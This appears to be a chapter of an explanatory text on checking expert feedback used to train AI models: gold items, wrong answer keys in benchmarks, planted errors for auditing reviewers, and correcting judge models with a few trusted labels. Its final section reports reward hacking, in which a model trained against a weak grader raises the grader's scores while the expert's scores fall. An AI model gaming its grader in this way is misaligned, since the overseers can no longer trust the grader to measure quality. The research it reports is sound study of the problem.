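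Liu and colleagues prove that, even under the best contract of this kind, the chance that an annotator who works as carefully as the company wants will miss the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 50 questions to 100 cuts that chance by about a third. The chance of failing through bad luck would fall exponentially if her level of care never changed, but a more accurate test lets her ease off further without much risk, which moves her closer to the pass mark, where luck still matters.

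Liu and colleagues draw two rules from the model. A golden question needs an answer that is certain, because if careful people split evenly on it, a considered choice looks the same as a random one. It also needs to resemble the ordinary questions, or annotators will spend their effort on the golden ones alone. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

To find such questions cheaply, they score both answers in every pair with a reward model and pick the pairs where it predicts with the most confidence which answer people prefer. They tried this on six preference datasets. On most of them, the model's prediction matched the existing label for more than 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth.

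They then recruited 90 people online and asked each to choose the safer of two answers to nine questions, two of which were golden. Half of the people saw golden questions that looked like the rest. The other half saw the same two questions with an instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone knew that the bonus depended on a hidden check. The table shows how people did on the other seven questions.

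| Type of golden question | People who got both right | People who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Carries an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful people from careless ones slightly better, but the two gaps differ by about four points, less than a third of one question out of seven. With 45 people in each half, that difference could easily be chance.

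When a reward model chooses the gold items for auditing expert feedback, it picks pairs it can already judge, so the audit tests whether a specialist is paying attention but reveals little about whether she has expertise the model lacks. A reward model that learned the outdated rule would also put some wrong answers into the key. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts screen the model's picks, which would catch those errors if the experts know the newer rule.

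### Four sources of right answers

Sources of right answers differ in how much they depend on somebody's opinion, and computer-checked proofs depend on it least. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step, so nobody needs to judge whether the proof is convincing. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a benchmark that uses Lean to check AI systems' attempts to prove or disprove 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026.

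People have to judge whether the Lean version of a problem means the same thing as the original. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* also lists the work of translating into Lean among the benchmark's limitations, because a system must formalise its result as well as find it. For another set of open problems, a program tests each proposed solution, but Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that a solution counts towards the headline results only after a mathematician confirms it.

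An experiment or a later outcome is the next best source of right answers. Genetic tests settle some predictions quickly, but treatment outcomes are less informative. If the better of two drugs helps 70% of patients and the worse one helps 50%, one patient's recovery raises the odds that she took the better drug by a factor of only 1.4.

A panel's consensus rests entirely on opinion, but discussion can correct individual oversights, as it did for the three pathologists who set the reference diagnoses in the breast biopsy study. A single authority is usually the weakest source because nobody checks for mistakes, except in fields where the authority's decision settles the question. In tax law, for example, a ruling by the highest court is the right answer until the law changes.

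| Source | What people still have to judge | A field that can use it | A field that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checked by computer | Whether the formal statement matches the question | Research mathematics | Treatment of a rare disease |
| Experiment or later outcome | Whether the test was sound and relevant | Genetic diagnosis | Ethics |
| Panel's consensus | The whole question, after hearing one another's reasons | Pathology | Conceptual alignment research |
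| Single authority | The whole question | Tax law | Philosophy |

Conceptual alignment researchers study how people could keep very capable AI systems doing what people intend, using argument and few experiments. They disagree about basic premises, so a panel's verdict would depend heavily on who sat on it. Philosophy has the same difficulty. A computer can check whether a philosopher's conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the premises are true.

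A developer can still write gold items for parts of the work in these fields. The items could test whether a specialist notices that a critique misquotes the argument it attacks, or that a conclusion contradicts an earlier step. A specialist who fails them is probably a poor judge of arguments, but one who passes may still be bad at telling a promising idea from an empty one, which is mostly what the developer would be paying for.

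### Who decides that an experiment worked?

Even an experiment needs someone to judge whether the experimenters did it properly. The sociologist Harry Collins described this problem, which he called the experimenter's regress, in *Changing Order* (1985). His best-known case is the early search for gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built their own detectors and mostly found nothing.

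To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. A working detector would register waves if and only if strong enough waves were arriving. So physicists first needed to know whether such waves were arriving, which was what they had built the detectors to find out.

One way out is to calibrate the detector by feeding it an artificial signal of known strength. Collins replied that this assumes the artificial signal resembles the real one, which was part of the dispute. The philosopher Allan Franklin objected that Collins gave too little credit to the evidence. Calibration had favoured Weber's critics, who had also found an error in one of his computer programs. Franklin seems to be right about Weber, since physicists had good reasons to reject his results. But those reasons were still judgements about what makes an experiment competent, which only physicists could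 make.

The same dispute could arise over a gold item for the rare disease. Suppose the key marks drug A as the better choice because a patient took it and recovered. A specialist who prefers drug B might say that the patient had a different disease, or would have recovered anyway, and an engineer can't tell whether that is a fair objection or an excuse. This problem is small for a routine genetic test, since specialists already agree on how a laboratory should run one, but large when they dispute the method as much as the answer.

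### Errors in answer keys that experts wrote

Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They rejected questions that leading models could answer, then sent the rest to reviewers with graduate degrees. Many questions were so specialised that the makers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full.

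Rejecting questions that models can answer raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong and a model gives the true answer, the model appears to fail and the question stays in. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models were marked as failing. If just 5% of those attempts had a wrong key, and no model ever gave the same wrong answer as the key, about 3,500 of the 13,000 would have been wrong, or 27%. Some attempts were probably revisions of earlier questions, so this calculation only illustrates how a small error rate among question writers can become a large one in the finished test.

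In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

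The makers give lower figures. They had students from leading American universities solve samples of 200 questions, and the organisers, authors and students discussed each disputed answer until they agreed. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The latter figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counts against an answer, a rule they say is close to FutureHouse's method and gives a similar result. They object to that rule because in several cases one reviewer knew something essential, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

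This is a good reason to consult several reviewers, but it is also a reason not to outvote a lone dissenter, who may know of a paper that proves the answer wrong. The makers add that some questions draw on their writers' own laboratory experience, which outsiders cannot easily check against published work. That may be true, but a developer could not check such an answer either, so it would make a poor gold item.

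A larger correction followed in February 2026 with *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had outside experts judge every question and answer, compared the answers with repeated attempts by several models, and left the final decision to their own experts. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged and revised another 1,143 after two expert teams had independently proposed repairs. Some of these revisions may have concerned only the explanation or the format. On items where they had found a faulty question or answer, eight models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the repairs. This supports the repairs only to a degree, because models had also helped to propose them.

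Zhai and colleagues left the other 689 items as uncertain. Some needed knowledge their reviewers lacked or involved disputes that experts had not resolved, and the team labelled each with the kind of specialist who might settle it. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, the natural sciences, biomedicine and computing, where other people could reproduce the result. A gold set for the rare disease might also contain many uncertain items, and the only specialists who could resolve them would be the twelve the developer wants to test.

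Errors at these rates would make it hard for an audit to distinguish more accurate specialists from less accurate ones. If the rare disease answer key were wrong on 29% of items, a specialist with 90% accuracy would match it 67% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy would match it 63% of the time. To tell them apart, the developer would need each specialist to judge about 790 gold items.

Answer keys that depend on running code have problems too. In 2024, professional developers screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped relying on the test because its tasks had increasingly leaked into models' training data, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about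 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

### Models pointed to the errors, and people confirmed them

Several of these checks used disagreement with a model to decide what people should review. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this on six physics benchmarks. For four of them, a physicist from the relevant subfield reviewed each question that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicist first decided whether the question made sense and the official answer was right, and then whether the model was wrong.

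There were 250 such failures, and the model was at fault in only 12. In 143 cases the question or the official answer was defective. In the other 95 the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer, sometimes for trivial reasons. For example, one official answer for the tension in a rope was √6P/18, and the grader rejected P/(3√6), which is equal to it. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists found defects in 86 of the 202 questions. Removing those questions raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

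For the other two benchmarks, the physicists reviewed questions the model passed as well as those it failed. They repaired questions where they could, for example by stating a convention that changed one answer by a factor of four. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, they reviewed only 56 of the 70 because too few available people knew the subfields.

Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, another test of research-level ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and promised a full human review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

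A person who knows the subject still decides each case by looking at the reasons, so the model is not the judge. The person often agrees with the answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of 73 multiple-choice statistics questions, in which people reviewed every question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys. The other reviewed questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models had not seen. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), statistical patterns in models' answers led an expert to 16 invalid questions that earlier human revisions had missed.

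Models can also introduce errors into an answer key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a set of medical calculations whose makers used GPT-4 to extract values from patients' notes. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a level that no living patient could have. In another, the key applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. An automatic audit flagged suspect items, and physicians ruled on them. The paper proposes keeping the unanswerable questions and changing their right answer to "not available". A developer could include similar questions among its gold items to test whether specialists admit when a patient's record lacks the information needed to choose an answer.

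An audit that looks for errors among the questions models got wrong misses any error the models share with the answer key. *Jais 3* (2026) acknowledges this limit in an audit of 69,168 questions for Arabic-language models. The audit removed 5.3% of the questions overall and 18.2% of those in a medical set, but it could not detect faults in questions where every selected model's answer matched the key. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared several automatic signals with expert review. The signals found between 22% and 44% of the flaws the experts had identified, but the sample contained only nine flaws, so these percentages are very rough.

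Before an audit, the developer should have several models answer the gold items and ask a specialist to recheck any item where the models disagree with the key. This check is inexpensive and would probably catch careless errors in the key.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A developer that pays reviewers to check the specialists' work can audit the reviewers by planting errors for them to find. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the theory behind this approach for a monitor whose checking takes effort and whose findings nobody else can see.

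In a 2010 working version, Rahman begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

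The same contract would work for a reviewer who checks specialists' written critiques, at an hour each. Let f be the share of critiques in which the developer has planted an error. In hours of pay, the reviewer earns

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1/f & \text{if she reports a planted error} \\ 1/(1-f) & \text{if she passes a critique with no planted error} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

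If f is 5%, catching a planted error pays 20 hours' wages and passing an untouched critique pays 1.05 hours' wages. A reviewer who checks everything earns an average of two hours' pay per critique for an hour's work. One who passes everything without reading earns an average of one hour's pay for no work, and so does one who reports an error every time. The three are equally well off, so a slightly higher reward makes honest checking the best choice.

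This assumes that untouched critiques contain no errors. In Rahman's model, workers who follow the contract never cause an unplanned fault, but specialists make mistakes of their own. A careful reviewer who reports one of these real errors earns nothing for it. She should still report it, because she can't tell which errors the developer planted and a planted one pays so much more. But if 10% of the untouched critiques contain a real error, her average falls to 1.9 hours' pay, and the developer has to raise the rewards by about 11% to keep checking worthwhile. Under this contract she also loses money whenever she finds a real error, which is what the developer most wants her to find. Paying her for real errors would again require a trusted person, who would examine her reports on untouched critiques.

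Rahman cites many real examples of planted tests. American airports add images of bombs to baggage inspectors' screens, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. In 2010, a few members of the teams searching for gravitational waves secretly added a false signal to the data. Their colleagues found it and spent months preparing to announce it before learning that it was fake.

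Planting an error can take much less work than writing a gold item. An engineer who knows nothing about the disease can multiply a dose by ten or delete the word "not" from a sound critique. These errors test whether a reviewer reads carefully. To test her knowledge, a specialist has to write errors that look right to anyone whose knowledge is out of date.

The contract is also vulnerable to collusion, as Rahman points out. If the worker tells the monitor what the employer has arranged, the monitor can collect the reward without checking. In a field of twelve specialists, one who recognised her own altered critique could warn the reviewer in a single message.

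Rahman answers the regress of monitors by proving that, under reasonable conditions, an employer does not need a second monitor to check the first. If the monitor shirks in a way that changes the pattern of reports, a contract like Bob's can penalise it. If the shirking never changes the pattern, the monitor's reports still catch the workers' lapses, so the employer loses nothing. But the contract, like Hurwicz's circle of guards, can only make a reviewer careful, and a careful reviewer can still be wrong.

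### When an audit marks down the better specialist

Specialists may learn to recognise the gold items, because the twelve know one another and will talk about unusual cases. Someone who recognised all 69 could judge those carefully and guess on the rest, scoring 90% in the audit while half of her other labels were wrong. Recognition also matters when an audit decides pay, because occasional checks motivate careful work only if specialists can't predict which pairs the developer will check. The developer can keep replacing the items, but each new one takes three hours of specialist time.

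Gold items may also be easier than the real work. Liu and colleagues' two rules are hard to satisfy together, because questions with certain answers are rarely typical of what a developer pays specialists to judge. Suppose the developer leaves out one presentation of the disease because the specialists disagree about it. The specialist with the outdated rule is right on 90% of the remaining pairs, so he does as well in the audit as his best colleague.

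An outdated answer key is worse, because it can rank a better specialist below a worse one. Suppose a rule that affects one item in nine changed after the developer wrote the gold items. A specialist who knows the new rule is right on 90% of all pairs, but the key marks most of her choices on the affected items wrong, so her score falls to 81%. With 69 items and a limit of 12 mistakes, the audit would flag her about 70% of the time. The specialist who still follows the old rule would score 91%. The developer can reduce this risk by dating each item, recording the evidence for its answer, and having someone review it when new research appears.

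A gold item can't be fair when several answers are defensible, as in the cases the three psychiatrists disagreed on, because the answer key can accept only one of them.

The audit's results can help find a bad item. If twelve specialists are each right on 90% of pairs and make independent mistakes, the chance that six or more of them miss a correctly keyed item is about 1 in 1,800. When that many miss an item, either the key is wrong or many of the specialists share a mistake, and the count can't show which. The developer could let specialists appeal an item in writing and cite their evidence, instead of deferring to the majority. Somebody who knows the disease would then have to read the appeal and rule on it.

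## Making a small amount of trusted judgement go further

Suppose the developer finds a thirteenth specialist, recently retired, whose verdicts it is willing to accept and who can spare 50 hours. At an hour per judgement, she could check 50 of the 1,000 labels. Computer scientists and statisticians have found ways to learn more from her time than whether those 50 labels are good.

### Why the manager has to rate something

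Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, considered a manager who pays a crowd of workers to rate items that other workers have produced. Some of the raters are reliable, but the manager doesn't know which. The others may guess, or collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The manager wants to find the best items but can personally rate only a few.

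The manager's own ratings are necessary if reliable raters may be in the minority. Suppose 100 people rate 100 essays, and 40 of them are honest. Another 40 copy the honest group's marks but shuffle the essays, so that the marks for essay 1 go to essay 58, for example. The two groups have the same size, internal agreement and spread of marks. Nothing in the ratings shows which group is honest, and collecting more ratings won't help. The Dawid–Skene method has a similar problem, since very good and very bad specialists can produce identical agreement rates. But if the manager rates a few of the essays herself, only one group's marks will fit hers.

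A judge model's preferences are ambiguous in the same way. If a judge tends to choose longer answers, those answers may be better or the judge may be biased towards length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that, in a standard statistical model of such comparisons, the data cannot show how much of the preference comes from quality and how much from bias. Software meant to remove the bias therefore relies on a built-in assumption, which a developer can test with a few trusted labels. Across fifteen judges, the bias towards length was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, so a developer would have to test each judge separately.

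### Finding the honest group

Steinhardt and colleagues reason that reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they should form one large group. If reliable raters make up half the crowd, at most two separate groups can be that large, and if they make up a tenth, at most ten can. The manager can compare each group's ratings with her own on a few randomly chosen items and keep the group that matches best.

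In a large crowd, two raters rarely rate the same items, so the manager can't form the groups by comparing people directly. Instead, an algorithm estimates a complete table, with a row for each rater and a column for each item, by finding a simple pattern that fits the available ratings. The reliable raters' rows should be nearly identical, which makes the table much simpler than if all the raters' opinions were unrelated. The algorithm also limits how many items each rater can place among the best. Otherwise, a spammer could gain influence by giving top marks to half the items when only a tenth deserve them.

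The theorem gives the amount of work that is enough. Let α be the share of raters who are reliable, β the share of items the manager wants to keep, and ε the loss of quality she will tolerate, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the manager rates k₀ items and each worker rates k, where

$$k_0 \approx \frac{1}{\beta\epsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad k \approx \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}$$

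With probability at least 99%, the average quality of the chosen items is then within ε of that of the best possible selection. When there are as many raters as items, neither number grows with the size of the crowd, so a manager needs to spend no more of her own time with a million workers than with 200,000.

The drawback is how many items the workers have to rate. If half the raters are reliable, half the items are good and the tolerance is 10%, the manager rates about 200 items, but each worker rates about 160,000. Halving the tolerance multiplies the manager's work by four and each worker's by sixteen. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the manager's workload is close to the minimum possible in many cases, but they think the workers' could probably be much smaller.

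### What carries over to twelve people

The guarantee does not cover a field of twelve specialists. When items outnumber raters, the theorem multiplies the ratings required from each rater by the number of items per rater. For 1,000 pairs, each specialist would have to provide about 13 million ratings, but there are only 1,000 pairs to rate. With these settings, raters could meet the requirement only if there were about 160,000 of them. Steinhardt and colleagues hope that someone will prove a bound of roughly 200 ratings per rater when there are as many raters as items. If that bound grew with items per rater in the same way, the developer would still need about 200 raters.

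Later work does not close this gap. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) extends the idea to other kinds of data and calls it "semi-verified" learning, in which a small checked set helps extract information from a large unchecked one. It also points out that the unchecked data cannot help without some assumption about them. *A Data Prism* (2017) gives a method that needs the same number of checked items however many items there are, but it relies on having far more workers than items.

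The principle, though, works with any number of people. Suppose seven of the twelve specialists follow the outdated rule and five know the newer one. The developer has all twelve judge ten pairs with that presentation, and they split into the same groups of seven and five nearly every time. A majority vote would favour the outdated rule. The retired specialist then judges five of the disputed pairs. If she is right 90% of the time and her mistakes are independent, there is a 99% chance that most of her five verdicts will support the right side. The developer can therefore use five hours of her time to learn which group's labels to believe on all 111 pairs that the rule affects.

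This works because the two groups disagree on a single question. If the specialists disagree for many unrelated reasons, she has to look into each one. And if all twelve follow the outdated rule, the developer won't see any disagreement. She could still expose the mistake by checking pairs at random, since about five or six of every 50 would involve that presentation and she would disagree with all the specialists on most of them.

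The result also depends on the retired specialist being right. Steinhardt and colleagues call raters reliable if they would, on average, rank the items roughly as the manager does. Their method therefore finds the items the manager would have chosen if she had rated them all. If the specialist learned the outdated rule herself, her five verdicts will support the group of seven.

### Correcting a judge model with 50 audited labels

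The developer may also want to know how good the labels are overall. Suppose the project grows to 2,000 labels. A judge model can grade all of them overnight, but nobody knows how far to trust it. The retired specialist is trustworthy but can audit only 50.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, give a way to combine the two. The developer takes the judge's average over all the labels, then uses the audit to measure how far the judge's average is off and corrects for it. Let f be the judge's verdict on a label and y the trusted person's, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With N labels in total and n in the audit, the estimated share that the trusted person would pass is

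$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose the judge passes 85% of the 2,000 labels. On the 50 audited labels, it passes 84% and the retired specialist passes 74%. The judge is therefore about ten percentage points too lenient, so the corrected estimate is 85% − 10% = 75%.

This correction removes the judge's bias however bad the judge is, provided the developer picks the audited labels at random. If the retired specialist audits only the labels that look suspicious, the correction will be too large. The estimate also reflects her opinion, which can be wrong. If she is right on 90% of pairs and her mistakes are independent of the specialists', a 75% pass rate means about 81% of their labels are right.

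A good judge makes the estimate more precise, but a poor one can make it less so. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n}}$$

The first term is tiny because the judge has graded 2,000 labels. The second depends on how much the difference between the judge's and the trusted person's verdicts varies from label to label. Suppose they disagree on 11 of the 50 audited labels (22%), with the judge passing eight that she fails and failing three that she passes. The standard error is then 6.5 percentage points. Using her 50 verdicts alone would give 6.2, so adding the judge's 2,000 grades makes the estimate slightly less precise.

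If they instead differ on only five labels (10%) and the judge is too lenient on all five, the standard error falls to 4.3 points. The judge's average bias is ten points in both cases, but a steady bias is easier to measure and subtract.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on scientific data for which they already had the answers. In one example, people had labelled more than a million photographs of galaxies. To show that over a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, a researcher would need 449 human labels without a model's predictions and 189 with them. For deforestation in the Amazon, the number of labels needed fell from 35 to 21. In all their examples, treating the model's predictions as real measurements produced a confidence interval that missed the true value.

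### Deciding how much weight to give the judge

A later version of the method lets the developer give the judge less weight when it is less informative. The estimate becomes the audit's average plus a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's average on all the labels and its average on the audited ones. Setting λ to zero ignores the judge, and setting it to one gives the original method. The best weight is about 0.42 when the judge and the trusted person disagree on 22% of labels, and 0.86 when they disagree on 10%.

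| | They differ on 22% | They differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, audit alone | 6.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Standard error, judge at full weight | 6.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Standard error, judge at best weight | 5.8 points | 4.3 points |
| Audits alone that would be as precise as the best weight | 57 | 106 |

In the first case, all the judge's work is worth seven extra audits.

Even this small gain assumes that the developer knows the best weight, but it has to estimate the weight from the same 50 labels. The inventors of the weighted method wrote that it always improves on using the labelled data alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only when there are many labels. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation between the judge and the trusted person has to exceed

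$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

or the developer would do better to ignore the judge. With 50 audited labels the threshold is 0.14, and with ten it is 0.35. The correlation in the 22% example is 0.36. Pass-or-fail verdicts do not follow a bell curve, so these thresholds are only a rough guide here, but they suggest that a ten-label audit would leave almost no gain. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to set the weight and to calculate the estimate tends to make the confidence interval too narrow.

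Arawjo (2026) used simulations to work out practical rules in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The gains become worthwhile when the squared correlation between judge and human reaches about 0.4, where the human labels are as useful as roughly one and a half times as many labels without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. The squared correlation is 0.13 in the 22% example and 0.54 in the 10% example. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels and warns against adjusting the judge using the same labels that will later correct it. If a developer rewrites the judge's instructions to match the retired specialist's 50 verdicts, the judge will look more accurate on those 50 than it is on the other 1,950.

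Many researchers skip the correction if the judge agrees well with people, but Arawjo's simulations show that this is unsafe. With pass-or-fail scores and a kappa of 0.81, usually called almost perfect agreement, tests on the uncorrected scores could still find a difference between two equally good groups 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For ratings on a scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A developer comparing two specialists could easily conclude that one writes better critiques when the judge just scores her style higher.

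### Where to spend the audits

The developer can also turn the calculation round and ask how many trusted judgements it needs. According to Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, if an ordinary study would need n* expert reviews, a study that adds a judge still needs at least

$$n^*(1-\rho^2)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts'. Suppose the target is the precision of 200 expert reviews and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 ratings from the judge, 65 expert reviews are enough. With a million, the developer would still need 60.

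It also helps to audit more labels where the judge predicts the expert poorly. Kim considers 1,000 items in two equal groups, with a squared correlation of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 expert reviews, the best plan uses 33 reviews in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94, compared with about 101 if the reviews were spread evenly. In Kim's examples, such allocation saves at most 13%, and often much less. For the rare disease, the developer might audit more pairs with the unusual presentation, then give each of those verdicts less weight in the average because such pairs would be overrepresented in the audit.

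*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applies a related idea to comparisons that people had already labelled. The model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and the weighted correction barely helped. A version that first identified the kinds of comparison on which the model tended to agree with people did significantly better.

The retired specialist might prefer to stop as soon as the answer is clear. With ordinary confidence intervals, a developer who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes intervals that remain valid whenever the developer stops, even if the developer uses the judge's verdicts to choose which items she audits next.

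### Why a judge rarely doubles the value of an audit

All these gains depend on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted person's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this correlation can't be very high when the judge is no better at the task than whoever it is grading. They treat the trusted verdicts as the truth. For pass-or-fail scores, they first show that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the trusted labels by more than

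$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

however many verdicts the judge adds. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts match the truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the party being graded succeeds. The judge can then at most double the value of the trusted labels.

The limit arises because a weak judge raises too many false alarms. Suppose a specialist and a judge are each right on 90% of pairs, and the judge grades her by making its own choice and checking whether hers matches. On 1,000 pairs, each makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, they never make the same mistake, so the judge fails all 100 of her wrong labels. But it also fails 100 of her right ones, on the pairs it gets wrong. Half of its objections are therefore mistaken, and finding that proportion requires trusted judgements.

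The next table gives the most that 50 trusted judgements could be worth for a specialist who is right on 90% of pairs. It assumes that the trusted person is always right and that the judge has graded a very large number of labels.

| Judge | Squared correlation | What 50 audits are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate, independent mistakes | 0.06 | 53 |
| 80% accurate, independent mistakes | 0.17 | 60 |
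| 90% accurate, independent mistakes | 0.39 | 82 |
| 90% accurate, never makes the specialist's mistakes | 0.44 | 90 |
| 97% accurate, independent mistakes | 0.73 | 187 |

The first judge is as accurate as the model in training and adds almost nothing. Only the last judge is more accurate than the specialist, so the limit of two doesn't apply to it. If the judge and the specialist make the same mistakes, the gains are smaller still.

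High agreement does not guarantee any gain. A judge that passed a random 90% of this specialist's labels would match the truth 82% of the time and have no bias on average, but its verdicts would contain no information about which labels were right.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two tests of language models. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers, using GPT-4 as the judge nearly doubled the value of the expert labels for some models but never fully doubled it for any. On a large multiple-choice test, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded a much weaker one.

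Dorner and colleagues' paper is about grading models, but the result also applies to grading people, because the proof uses only two sets of pass-or-fail scores. It doesn't matter whether a person or a model produced the work or the cheap verdicts. They note that the result applies to crowd workers who stand in for experts. It also applies when a judge model, or the general physician from the earlier example, grades the twelve specialists by deciding which answer is better.

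The limit doesn't apply in two situations that matter for expert feedback: when the work is poor, and when checking it is much easier than doing it. In the example with 2,000 labels, the trusted person passes only 74%, and in the better case the judge agrees with her on 90%. Because the agreement rate is higher than the pass rate, 50 audits are worth 106, slightly more than double. As an example of easier checking, a judge may be bad at choosing a treatment but good at noticing that a critique misquotes the guideline it cites. A judge that makes half as many grading mistakes as the specialist makes in her work could multiply the value of the audits by up to four.

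Even if a judge doubled the value of each audit, assessing every specialist would take the trusted person a lot of time. The 50 audits are enough to estimate the group's average, but they include only about four labels from each of the twelve specialists, which is almost useless for ranking them. In the earlier audit, it took 69 gold items to tell a specialist who is 90% accurate from one who is 80% accurate. If a judge halved that number, the trusted person would still need about 35 hours per specialist, or 420 hours in all.

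### Fresh critiques during training

A developer who estimates that 75% of the labels are good still doesn't know which quarter to remove. For training, the developer needs a grader that can score each new answer as the trusted person would. Ye and Benton studied how few expert critiques it takes to build such a grader, and how to stop the model being trained from exploiting the grader's flaws.

The small models were Qwen3-8B, which wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned the first experiment for a proposed AI alignment research project. Two stronger models stood in for the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. Each wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score out of 100.

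Ye and Benton first trained each small model directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 graded samples. Scores rose by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans, and they treated these rises as the full possible gain. They then replaced the expert with a grader as weak as the model in training. At first, the expert's scores rose along with the grader's. Within a few hundred training steps, the expert's scores began to fall while the grader's kept rising, because the model had learned to raise the grader's scores in ways that lowered the expert's. Even at the best point before the fall, this training recovered only 8% of the possible gain for the stories and 39% for the plans.

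The more successful method pauses training to update the grader. The expert critiques a first batch of outputs, and the developer trains the weak grader to reproduce those critiques. The small model then trains against this grader for a few hundred steps. Before the grader becomes too unreliable, the developer pauses training, has the expert critique the model's latest outputs, retrains the grader on those critiques, and resumes.

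This recovered the whole gain on both tasks. Compared with training directly on the expert's scores, it used a third as many expert samples for the stories and a tenth as many for the plans. For the stories, it still recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer samples.

The critiques had to cover recent outputs. When Ye and Benton restarted the story training from the beginning, a grader that had learned only from the first batch of critiques did not recover the full gain, but graders from the second and third rounds did. A model in training starts to write answers unlike any the expert has seen, and an old grader cannot score them reliably. The developer of the rare disease model should therefore keep some of its experts' time for later rounds.

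Specialists might not need to give scores, since graders trained only on written critiques did as well as those trained on both critiques and scores. The grader trained only on scores was less robust, and in each round the model learned to exploit it in fewer than 200 steps.

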